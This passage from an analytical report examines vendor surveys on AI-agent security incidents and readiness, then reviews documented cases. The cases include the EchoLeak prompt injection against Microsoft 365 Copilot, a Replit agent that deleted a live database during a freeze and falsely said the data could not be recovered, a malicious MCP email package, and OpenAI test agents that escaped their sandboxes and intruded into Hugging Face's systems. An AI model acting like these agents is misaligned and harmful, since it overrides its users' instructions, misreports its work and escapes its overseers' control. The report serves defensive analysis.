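This calculation is only an illustration. The proportions come from different samples, a near-miss and a suspicion can be the same event, and suspecting a stray server differs from suspecting an incident. A few of NeuralTrust's incidents may also have occurred at organisations that had not officially started, for instance because an employee ran an unregistered agent. Still, the calculation shows that the answer can nearly quadruple without any change in what the agents did. Firm size, the number of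 agents and self-selection could account for the remaining gap to 88% or 92%.

Readers can use the published methods to check how near-misses affect the results of VentureBeat's and EMA's surveys, and to correct roughly for organisations without agents in NeuralTrust's and Salt's. The methods don't isolate the effects of respondents' job titles, how they were recruited or when they were surveyed. To measure the effect of date, for example, a researcher would need to ask similar people the same question at two different times.

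### Sponsors and their questions

Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they asked about. Token Security, for example, sells tools that find agents and control their access. According to the press release, it financed the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then analysed and interpreted the data themselves. Independent analysis protects against calculation errors, but a sponsor that helps write the questions can still influence what counts as an incident and which problems respondents can choose from.

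A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the agent-security company Zenity, found that 47% of organisations had had an agent security incident in the past year, compared with 65% in the survey for Token. The Alliance published the two surveys within a few months of each other. Only 8% of respondents to the Zenity survey said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, which suggests that exceeding permissions is much more common than the incidents reported in either survey.

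NeuralTrust has the same commercial interest as the other vendors but published the lowest figure, which suggests that vendors do not simply inflate their numbers. It argued for urgency by stressing that most organisations lack comprehensive controls and that most leaders are worried. Sponsorship probably influences the surveys less through false answers than through broad questions and the choice of which result to put in the title.

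### What cybercrime surveys have taught

Researchers were studying errors in surveys of computer crime long before agents existed. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, examines how surveys estimate total losses. A few victims lose a great deal and most people lose nothing, so the total depends on a handful of answers that nobody verifies. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 adults, and one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. These errors don't cancel out, because people can report losses that never happened but can't report negative losses to balance them.

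This criticism applies most directly to monetary figures. NeuralTrust's statement that 40% of leaders estimate a loss of $1 million to $10 million is weaker still, because respondents estimated what a significant incident *could* cost, whether or not they had had one.

A yes-or-no question is safer, since one respondent out of 107 can move the result by only about a percentage point. But its errors are also lopsided when the event is rare. Suppose 5% of firms have had an agent breach and all of them say so. If 10% of the other firms also answer yes, because they misremember or count a near-miss, the result will be 14.5%, and about two-thirds of the yes answers will be wrong. Firms that forget a breach could lower the result by 5 points at most. If breaches are common, forgetting matters more. Working out which error dominates therefore requires knowing how common breaches are, which is what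 the survey is meant to measure.

Official surveys avoid some of these problems. For its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, the UK government interviewed people at 2,180 randomly selected businesses between August and December 2024. It found that 43% had identified a breach or attack in the past year, rising to 67% of medium-sized businesses and 74% of large ones (at least 250 employees). The definition is broad, and most affected businesses had received phishing messages. Random selection avoids bias in who is asked, but businesses can still refuse to take part, and the survey can't count attacks that no one noticed.

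The UK survey gives no figure for incidents involving AI agents, but it is a useful check on ServiceNow's result. If 74% of large UK businesses identified any attack, including a phishing email, then 88% with an *agent* incident is very high. Both figures could still be correct, because ServiceNow's survey is more recent, its respondents ran unusually many agents, and an agent's own mistake could count as an incident in it without being a breach or attack under the UK survey's definition. Even so, the comparison makes it implausible that 88% describes British firms in general. A government could settle much of the question by adding three items to a survey like the UK one: whether the organisation runs agents, whether it has confirmed a security incident involving one, and whether anyone suffered a loss.

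### How the figures change in retelling

Press accounts often leave out wording that affects how high or low a figure is. OODA Loop writes that 88% of Gravitee's respondents "reported AI agent security incidents", omitting the word "suspected". ITPro's article on Salt's survey gives the full wording but opens with the claim that half of enterprises have had to deal with an agent taking unauthorised actions. ITPro's later article on ServiceNow's survey says that nearly half of Salt's respondents "had observed" such an action, although Salt's figure included suspected actions.

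A sponsor's own report can describe its survey results inconsistently. NeuralTrust asked about a "security incident" and charted the answers, but wrote in the caption beside the chart that one in five chief information security officers report a "security breach". It also used "breach" in the executive summary, where it wrote that 72% of enterprises "have implemented or are scaling" agents. The report's adoption chart shows that 54% had begun at least a pilot.

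NeuralTrust's breakdown of incident types doesn't make clear which respondents its percentages cover. It lists prompt injection at 68% and data leakage at 61% and labels the chart as based on 164 respondents, but only about 32 of them reported an incident of any kind. If the percentages refer to those 32, about 22 organisations had a prompt-injection incident. If they refer to all 164, about 111 did, including at least 79 that had said they had no incident.

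The Alliance's press release says that 65% of respondents had incidents and that "as a result, 61% reported data exposure", which could mean 61% of all respondents. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* makes clear that it means 61% of those with incidents. Data exposure therefore affected about 40% of the whole sample, and financial losses about 23%.

EMA found that 65% of organisations had had an agent act out of scope; 29% reported a business impact and 36% caught a near-miss. Its press release describes the second group as "another 36%", which, read literally, brings the total to 101%. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* understates the harm by reporting the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would make it 19% of the sample. It also quotes EMA's report as calling the result a "65% incident rate",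 although the figure is a prevalence and more than half of it consists of near-misses. Mascellino (2026) kept EMA's out-of-scope wording in the headline, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

Figures are sometimes attributed to the wrong survey. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* attributes VentureBeat's 54% to Gravitee's survey of just over 900 people. The figure comes from a self-selected sample of 107 and includes near-misses, which No-Code IRL counts as incidents. Gravitee's 88% of 750 executives and AvePoint's 88.4% of 750 IT leaders are even easier to confuse. Readers might take them for one survey reported twice, or for two surveys that confirm each other, but Gravitee's figure covers incidents that people experienced or suspected, while AvePoint's covers breaches.

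### Why ask practitioners at all

Despite these faults, surveys capture events that no other source records. Two of 1Password's respondents described failures at mid-sized companies. At one, an agent with overly broad permissions took data from the wrong system, and the company took a while to trace the resulting errors in its reports. At the other, an agent used an expired credential without anyone knowing, and the company had a major outage. Neither failure involved an attacker or a software flaw with a CVE number, and neither company had an obvious reason to publish what had happened. An anonymous questionnaire lets respondents disclose such failures at little risk.

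Surveys can also undercount incidents, because respondents report only what their organisations noticed. A mail agent that forwards a salary list, for example, may leave few signs. About 4% of the organisations EMA surveyed first learned of trouble from a customer or outside partner. A few of VentureBeat's respondents either ran no agents in production or did not track such events. The same survey can therefore overcount suspicions and miss successful thefts, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to be equal.

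The most informative results separate confirmed events from the rest. VentureBeat's 18% and NeuralTrust's 19.5% are close, though one covers a year and the other has no time limit. EMA found a measurable business impact at 29% of organisations, and 33% of the agent-using developers surveyed by 1Password reported a breach or incident, broadly defined. These results suggest that confirmed agent incidents are already fairly common among organisations that use agents and answer surveys about them. AvePoint's 88.4% is much higher, and without its definition of a breach it is hard to tell whether AvePoint found more incidents or counted more things as incidents. The figures between 50% and 98% are better evidence that agents often do something their owners did not intend, but we can infer little from them about how often this causes harm.

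## What surveys say about readiness

Surveys that count incidents usually also ask whether organisations could prevent, notice or stop one. Headlines use "readiness" for three different things: stated confidence, reported controls and controls shown to work. A firm states confidence when it says it is confident its email agent can't reach files it doesn't need. It reports a control when it says it has restricted the agent to two folders. The control is shown to work only once someone has told the agent to open another folder, such as the salary folder, and seen the request fail. Almost all published figures measure stated confidence or reported controls.

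### Confidence compared with controls

In a survey for Cequence, the research firm EMA questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of these leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said their agents received least-privilege access, meaning just the permissions a task requires, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026).

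Since 67.3% did not report least privilege and only about 6% lacked confidence, at least 61% of respondents were confident without it. The confident 94% consisted of 48.5% who were "very confident" and 45.5% who were "somewhat confident". Some may have had good reason, since 38.1% of respondents gave agents broad access that someone reviews periodically, and they could believe that the reviews catch any excess. The other arrangements are harder to defend. 7.9% of organisations rarely or never review broad access, nearly 11% give an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% have no consistent process. Even if everyone who lacked confidence belonged to these groups, about a fifth of all respondents were confident in access that nobody had limited or regularly checked.

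Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, thinks such confidence usually reflects compliance. In his view, staff follow a workflow and agree to a set of rules, so everyone assumes the agent is secure. This is plausible, although his company sells the technical enforcement he says is missing.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security has a similar gap. In *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, Salivio (2026) reports that 68% of respondents claimed strong visibility into their agents, while 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, 41% of them more than once. At least half of the respondents must have done both. A discovery shows that a firm's earlier list was incomplete, but also that somebody was looking. The 18% that found nothing may have had no unregistered agents, or no means of finding them. In its headline, the Cloud Security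 Alliance says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents were describing agents they had already found.

Answers also depend on the respondent's rank. In a survey for the software company OpenText, the Ponemon Institute asked 1,878 IT and security practitioners whether their organisations had tools or processes to respond to prompt injection and to tool misuse that leaks data. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 65% of top executives said yes, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. Unless the two groups work at very different organisations, many answers must be wrong. Technicians are more likely to know whether a tool is running, though they may not know about a process that another department handles.

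### Finding, tracing and stopping an agent

Several surveys cover the same abilities with differently worded questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports on a survey for Strata, which sells identity software. Salt Security asked about tracing and stopping agents in its survey for the second half of 2026. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope supported, draws on a survey of 1,253 security and IT professionals.

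| Ability | Survey | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, centralised inventory of agents | EMA | 53% |
| Real-time registry of agents | Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 21% |
| Easily produce a complete record of one agent's past 30 days | EMA | At most 54% |
| Reliably trace agents' actions across all environments | Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 28% |
| Reconstruct within minutes everything an agent did yesterday | Salt | 15.7% |
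| Consistently trace every agent's full path from instruction to outcome | Salt | 12.5% |
| Detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes | EMA | 32% |
| Automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | Salt | 17.5% |
| Automatically block out-of-scope actions | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token | 11% |
| Prevent a risky action before it happens | Cybersecurity Insiders | 9%, and another 24% for some actions |

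Fewer organisations report having a capability when the question defines it more strictly. Roughly half say they have a complete list of their agents, as do about half of ServiceNow's respondents, but far fewer say they have one that updates in real time. Under every wording, only a minority say they can stop an agent automatically, and the share falls to between a tenth and a fifth on the stricter questions. The surveys recruited different people, so the table can't be used to rank the sponsors' customers or countries, but one badly worded question is unlikely to explain why they all found that only a minority can stop agents automatically.

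Even the response described in the least strict of the survey questions about stopping an agent may be too slow. A mail agent can send the salary list in seconds, so containing it four minutes later would only prevent further thefts. Another 55% of EMA's respondents would need hours and manual steps to contain an agent.

Some headlines make organisations look less prepared than their survey answers suggest. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* shows that the widely reported 47% of organisations EMA surveyed that can't reliably inventory their agents includes 18% that keep a manual inventory. A manual inventory may be adequate for a few agents, though probably not for dozens. Cybersecurity Insiders states that 91% of organisations cannot stop an agent before it acts, but this figure includes the 24% that can stop some actions. Its percentages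 also appear to cover all respondents, including the 44% that had banned agents or kept them in experiments and sandboxes.

Most of these answers are estimates. Salt Security asked how long an organisation would need to work out everything one of its agents had done the day before. Respondents could have timed this work on a real agent, but they didn't have to. Outside assessors have sometimes found less readiness than the surveys report. Mandiant's consultants said that the clients whose AI projects they assessed generally had no register of applications. Those clients may not be typical, but a consultant can learn more by asking to see the register than by sending a questionnaire.

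A working control can also be incomplete. NemoClaw's sandbox, for example, stopped only some of the attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried. A firm that used it could truthfully report having a sandbox, but its answer would not show which attacks still worked. EMA found that 36% of organisations caught an out-of-scope action before it did damage. This is the closest the surveys come to demonstrating a control, but the organisations could have caught the action through an automatic block, an alert employee or luck.

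### Where Cisco's 29% comes from

In 2026, Cisco, which sells networking and security products, wrote that 83% of organisations it surveyed had planned to deploy agents but only 29% felt "truly ready to leverage these technologies securely". It dated the finding to the start of 2025 and did not name the survey. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* then reported that 29% were prepared to secure their deployments, while SecurityInfoWatch's *Cisco Warns of ‘Connective Tissue’ Risks in State of AI Security 2026* reported that 29% felt prepared to deploy agents securely.

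The most likely origin is Cisco's *AI Readiness Index* (2025), which contains the same 83%. Its survey covered 8,000 senior IT and business leaders responsible for AI strategy at organisations with more than 500 employees (Cisco, 2025). In the index, 29% is the share "fully equipped to detect or prevent AI-specific threats", which include threats to chat models and any other AI system. The share fully equipped to control and secure agents is 31%. If this is the source, the repeated 29% is close to the figure for agents but measures readiness for AI threats in general. Cisco published the index in October 2025, which doesn't fit the dates well, so the number may come from an earlier survey.

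Both figures measure stated confidence. A firm that could handle most threats would also have to choose a lower answer than "fully", so the remaining 69% or 71% are not necessarily unprepared.

The figure of 21% also recurs by chance, which can make it seem confirmed. In addition to the 21% with a real-time registry, BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds* reports that 21% of respondents to the Alliance's survey for Token had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, and 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents. According to 24x7 Magazine, 21% of respondents to a survey by the access-management company Apono felt prepared to manage attacks involving agents. These are answers to four different questions, and a firm could answer yes to one and no to the other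 three.

### What respondents expect to happen

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 leaders at large organisations in February 2026. Of these, 97% expected a material security or fraud incident driven by an AI agent within 12 months, and 49% expected one within six. "Material" covered financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure, and the agent could belong to the organisation or to an attacker.

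A forecast like this is not evidence that incidents are happening. The respondents read much of the same news and hear the same sales pitches, so 300 similar answers are not 300 independent observations. The published wording doesn't specify where the incident would occur, so respondents could agree if they expected one at some large company, not necessarily their own. The share of people who expect an event can also differ from the share who will experience it. If all 300 leaders correctly put their own firm's chance at 60%, all of them could say they expected an incident, but only about 180 firms would have one.

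Arkose could check the forecast by asking the same people what happened during the six-month period, which ended in August 2026. In VentureBeat's June 2026 survey, 18% reported a confirmed agent incident in the past year. This suggests that 97% is much too high if Arkose's respondents meant their own organisations, although VentureBeat also surveyed smaller firms. Checking might be difficult, however, because only 26% of Arkose's respondents were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

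Respondents' views also varied with their jobs. Overall, 87% agreed that agents with legitimate credentials pose a greater insider threat than human employees, but the share ranged from 76% among identity leaders to 100% among AI executives. Arkose suggests that identity teams find the risk familiar because they already manage accounts used by software. If so, some of the concern comes from respondents' unfamiliarity with agents.

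In Arkose's survey, 78% of respondents believed their current tools could recognise malicious agents, and about 72% worried about keeping up as attacks evolve. A firm could reasonably be confident in its present defences and still fear future attacks, but neither view is evidence of how well its tools perform now.

### Whether readiness is changing

These surveys rarely ask similar people the same question at different times, which is necessary to measure a trend. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, the survey for Zenity, collected 445 responses in September and November 2025, and the survey for Token followed in January 2026. The two surveys had different sponsors and questions, so we can't treat the difference between their incident figures as a change over those months.

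Salt publishes survey results twice a year, but its two 2026 editions emphasised different results. Schwake (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Security is Here*, reports from the first edition that 48.9% of organisations could not monitor traffic between machines, including their agents. The headline findings on tracing and stopping agents come from the second. An organisation might be able to monitor this traffic but not trace an agent's full path, so comparing the two editions' findings would not show whether readiness had improved or declined.

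In each of the three years Cisco has run its index, about 13% of organisations have qualified for its most-ready group. Cisco defines this group by readiness for AI in general, including strategy, budgets and computing infrastructure, so its steady size is weak evidence of whether firms have become better at securing agents.

Cybersecurity Insiders asked respondents to compare their confidence in defending AI systems with a year earlier. More had gained confidence than lost it, with 31% somewhat more confident and others significantly more, against 29% who felt less confident. The report headlines the result "Confidence is slipping" because of that 29%. The answers also rely on respondents' memory of their earlier confidence.

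VentureBeat does seem to have repeated one question. Claw Times reports that 50% of respondents ranked auditability as a top concern in January 2026, 28% in February and 65% in March. It attributes the swing to a rush to deploy agents, after which teams realised they had no record of what their agents did. A change in who volunteered to answer each month seems more likely, because organisations seldom reverse their priorities twice in a quarter. Even a real rise in concern would not mean that more firms kept logs.

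### Recommended controls and missing questions

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) in June. The brief recommends limiting each agent's data and actions to what its task needs, running it in a sandbox, restricting its network connections, monitoring it, and keeping audit logs where appropriate. It also recommends that a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions and be able to take over. The brief doesn't discuss inventories, but it treats NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework as still relevant, which includes keeping inventories of an organisation's software and services.

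| Control | What the surveys ask | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Whether a list exists and how it is updated | How many agents a search finds that are missing from the list |
| Least privilege | How agents receive access and when someone checks it | Whether one agent combines private data, outside content and a way to send data out |
| Approval of consequential actions | Whether people review higher-risk actions | How often reviewers refuse, and whether they see enough to judge |
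| Logging | Whether staff could reconstruct an agent's actions | Whether they have tried, and whether the agent can alter the log |
| A means to stop an agent | Whether stopping is automatic or manual | Whether it also cancels credentials and halts agents that received delegated work |
| Sandbox and network limits | Almost nothing | How many agents run under such limits, and whether the limits withstand attack |

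The last row shows the most serious omission. The Forum calls controls of this kind a core part of limiting what an agent can access, because planted text cannot override them. Yet the published survey results concentrate on identity, visibility and governance, areas in which many of the sponsors sell products.

Cybersecurity Insiders comes closest to asking about dangerous combinations. It found that 40% of organisations let AI tools write to email, 8% let them write to systems that manage identities, and 29% allowed only reading. Write access to email can complete the "lethal trifecta", but the survey doesn't show how many of the 40% let the tools send messages to anyone rather than only save drafts.

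Connections to outside tools receive more attention. In EMA's survey, about 14% of organisations let agents connect through MCP without restriction. Most kept a list of approved tools, but only 49% of those had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it. Without regular review, a list offers limited protection because a tool's maker can change the tool after it has been approved.

Some respondents may also have misunderstood questions about least privilege. EMA recommends checking an agent's authority at the moment it acts, and 34% of its respondents said they did. The Forum says more research is needed on a stricter version, in which an agent receives permissions for one task and loses them immediately afterwards. Some of the 34% may have meant the ordinary check that a mail server makes when it accepts a valid access token, which would have allowed the theft of the salary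 list.

### Recklessness or caution

Vendors mostly read these results as evidence that firms are deploying agents recklessly. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) notes a gap between deployment and security in most of the research the firm sees and conducts. In EMA's survey, 46% of organisations were already scaling agents across departments, and in Arkose's, 57% had no formal governance controls for agents. Some firms also seem slow to learn from near-misses. Of Cybersecurity Insiders' respondents, 39% reported a near-miss in which AI exposed sensitive data, and 17% had one but had not changed their approach. The report describes the 17% as a share of those with near-misses, but the chart's figures add up only if it is a share of all respondents, which would mean that about 44% of the organisations with a near-miss had not changed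 their approach.

Other survey answers suggest that organisations are cautious about deploying agents. Apono found that 98% of security leaders had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of agent projects because of security and data concerns. One extra review step was enough to be counted, and 77% described the effect as moderate, so the figure does not imply major disruption. 24x7 Magazine's report of the survey gives no sample size. EMA found more specifically that 67.8% of organisations had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. SecureWorld relays EMA's view that this shows governance is being applied late. It may equally show that reviews are working, since one of their purposes is to prevent unsafe launches.

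In the Alliance's survey for Token, 53% of organisations had people review agents' higher-risk actions, and only 13% let agents act fully autonomously. The protection this offers depends on the reviewer. The Forum warns that prompts can create an illusion of oversight if users click through them, and none of these surveys measures how often that happens.

Slow adoption is weaker evidence of caution, because firms also wait for reasons other than security. Only 38% of Ponemon's respondents had fully or partly adopted agents. Asked why their organisation would not adopt them, 43% cited a lack of risk and security controls, but 38% cited complex integration and 32% high costs. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* lists uncertain returns first among the reasons projects stay in pilots.

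According to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to *most* of their agent pilots that did not reach production. Of the respondents, 19% said these pilots had been paused indefinitely and 12% said they had been formally discontinued or abandoned. These figures are shares of organisations, not of pilots, but SecureWorld reports that 30% of agent pilots have been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. It also says that most of those pilots left live credentials behind, though the coverage gives no count of credentials that still work. Leftover credentials are still a credible risk, because few organisations have a formal process for retiring an agent.

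Separating launch from operation makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Many firms review an agent before they deploy it, and some delay the launch over security. Far fewer check the agent's authority when it acts, can stop it automatically or have a formal process for retiring it. Firms often buy ordinary software in a similar way, with most of the scrutiny before the purchase. This suits agents poorly, because an agent that passed its review can read a stranger's email months later and do something no reviewer considered. The surveys support the criticism that controls on running agents have fallen behind controls on launching them, though "reckless" is probably too strong for firms that delay launches over security.

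## What documented incidents show

Surveys can count incidents such as a deleted database, but explaining why an agent had permission to delete it and why nobody stopped the deletion requires reconstructing the event. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that agent security has an extensive academic literature but relatively few documented operational incidents, so conclusions about what happens in deployment depend heavily on a handful of well-described cases.

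Three of the six cases below concern products that customers used: an office assistant, a coding agent and an email tool. In the other three, all from 2026, AI developers were running the agents themselves, and the agents reached systems belonging to someone else.

### EchoLeak, a flaw with no known victim

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. Copilot had few of the powers that people associate with agents and could not send email by itself, but it could read whatever the employee using it could read. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this included chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Data could still get out because displaying one of Copilot's answers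 could make the employee's computer contact an outside server.

An attack would begin with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering a question, it could collect confidential material and leak it. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. Accounts differ on whether the employee had to ask Copilot something first. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, while Reddy and Gujral and Kumar and colleagues describe the employee asking a question first. If they are right, an employee who never used Copilot was not at risk.

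Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw after studying how Copilot worked for about three months. It told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May and deployed a full fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim held back its research until the work was complete, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw of this kind. He said part of the delay was because the flaw was new, and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

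Nobody has documented a victim, and Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected its customers. Gruss agreed that there was no evidence of anyone targeting them, although he said Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed. His agreement makes Microsoft's account somewhat more credible, because a worse story would have suited his company. But victims would have had trouble recognising an attack, since the planted text included an instruction not to mention the email and the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The lack of reports from customers is therefore weak evidence that no attacks occurred. Microsoft's own records would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot check them.

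Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit and the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" from an AI system in live use. They also write that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. Both statements can be true only if the data was extracted during the researchers' tests, which would make EchoLeak a demonstrated exploit in this report's terms. Kumar and colleagues record it that way, despite the paper's title.

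The case shows that a stranger's email could steer a widely used product despite defences built to prevent this. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, its filter for outside links, and its list of permitted web addresses. Fixing this flaw did not end the problem for the product family, as Pustozerova and colleagues also list ShareLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio with a 2026 CVE number.

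### A deleted database and no attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a database without any attacker's involvement. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from users' descriptions. The agent could change code and run commands. Lemkin had not realised that it could run them on the database that held the application's real records. SaaStr says it never imagined the test and live versions would share a single database.

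After nine days of work, Lemkin declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. He repeated the instruction, eleven times in capital letters. When some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The freeze was only text in the agent's context. The surrounding software did not block commands to enforce the pause Lemkin had asked for, and SaaStr says the platform could not enforce one at the time. An office manager relies on the same kind of protection if she tells her mail agent never to send out the salary list but leaves it able to read the file and email strangers.

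The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it. News reports emphasised the agent's explanation of its behaviour, including its statement that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). That explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model produces such statements in the same way as any other text, and this one had just been wrong about the recovery. According to SaaStr, the agent wrongly said the data was unrecoverable because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

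Some records of the case overstate the loss. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with machine-written text in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", and Kumar and colleagues write of "real data loss", but the owner got the database back. The realised harm was disruption to a project still under construction and the time it took to restore the records, which is much less than "permanent data loss" suggests. The mistake is easy to make because the first reports of an incident often appear before anyone knows how it ended.

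Lemkin, who was working with the agent at the time, noticed the deletion himself and announced it on X on 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly, "We saw Jason's post", and called the deletion unacceptable. According to SaaStr, Masad announced within 72 hours of the problems that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, make restoration easier and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

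Lemkin's large following probably helped make the case public so quickly. Two of 1Password's survey respondents described agent failures that became known only through the questionnaire.

### An email tool that copied the mail

The third customer case involved a real attacker and a theft that worked. Someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let an agent send messages through the commercial email service Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm. The security company Koi found that the impostor had taken the code from Postmark's genuine project and released it under the same name.

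Installing the Postmark-MCP package let an agent send email and gave the package access to every outgoing message. Fifteen earlier versions did only what was advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025 according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to an address the attacker controlled. The messages at risk included password resets, invoices and internal memos.

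The agent wrote the email its user wanted and called the tool its user had chosen, and the package then sent a copy to the attacker. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked just as much. The same line of code would also have worked in a package for conventional software, so Koi goes too far when it treats the case as proof that the whole design of MCP is broken. Its better point is that an agent may use such a tool hundreds of times without anyone looking at a single message.

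Koi, which sells software that vets packages, says its software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behavior had changed. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reported the finding before the end of September, less than two weeks after the harmful release. That is fast, but a firm that had checked and approved version 1.0.15 could still have received the harmful update.

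Koi asked the developer for an explanation but received none. The developer then deleted the package from npm, which protected new users, but installed copies kept sending mail to the attacker until their owners removed them. Postmark advised users to delete the package, search their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

Koi admits that its estimate of the damage is a guess. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each of the resulting 300 was an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at a little over 1,643, only slightly more than one week at Koi's rate. Some downloads are repeats or come from automated systems, and anyone who stayed on an earlier version had a clean copy. Assuming instead that 5% of the 1,643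 downloads led to an active installation of the harmful version gives about 80 organisations losing 800 to 4,000 emails a day, though there is no more evidence for 5% than for 20%.

Koi names no victim. The code leaves little doubt about what happened when an agent sent mail through version 1.0.16, but the number of affected deployments is unknown.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of the 2026 cases arose during testing rather than customer use. In July, OpenAI was measuring the cybersecurity skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The agents could run code inside sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that customers' versions carry so that it could measure the most the models could do. While looking for solutions to the test's tasks, and with no attacker involved,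 the agents went beyond their intended environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Although the incident arose in a test, it affected outside parties. Under Kumar and colleagues' coding rules, a controlled test with such effects can still count as realised harm.

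The sequence below comes mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in a training run reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI observes such access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers and extend it |
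| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports |

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools. It worked out that an autonomous agent system was behind the intrusion but did not know whose system it was. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which language model powered the agents.

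OpenAI said on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That is accurate for OpenAI's network, but the same statement acknowledges that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its side by the time the two teams spoke. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds a detail from a conference talk that OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

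Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. By OpenAI's own account, people inside the company saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the incident in July did not understand the extent of the agents' communication. They dealt with an outage and a set of security holes, and then testing continued. The alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the unauthorised access on 26 May. The weak point in this case was getting a concern from the person who noticed it to someone with the authority to stop the work. The readiness surveys don't ask whether organisations can do this; they mostly ask whether an organisation can monitor and trace its agents.

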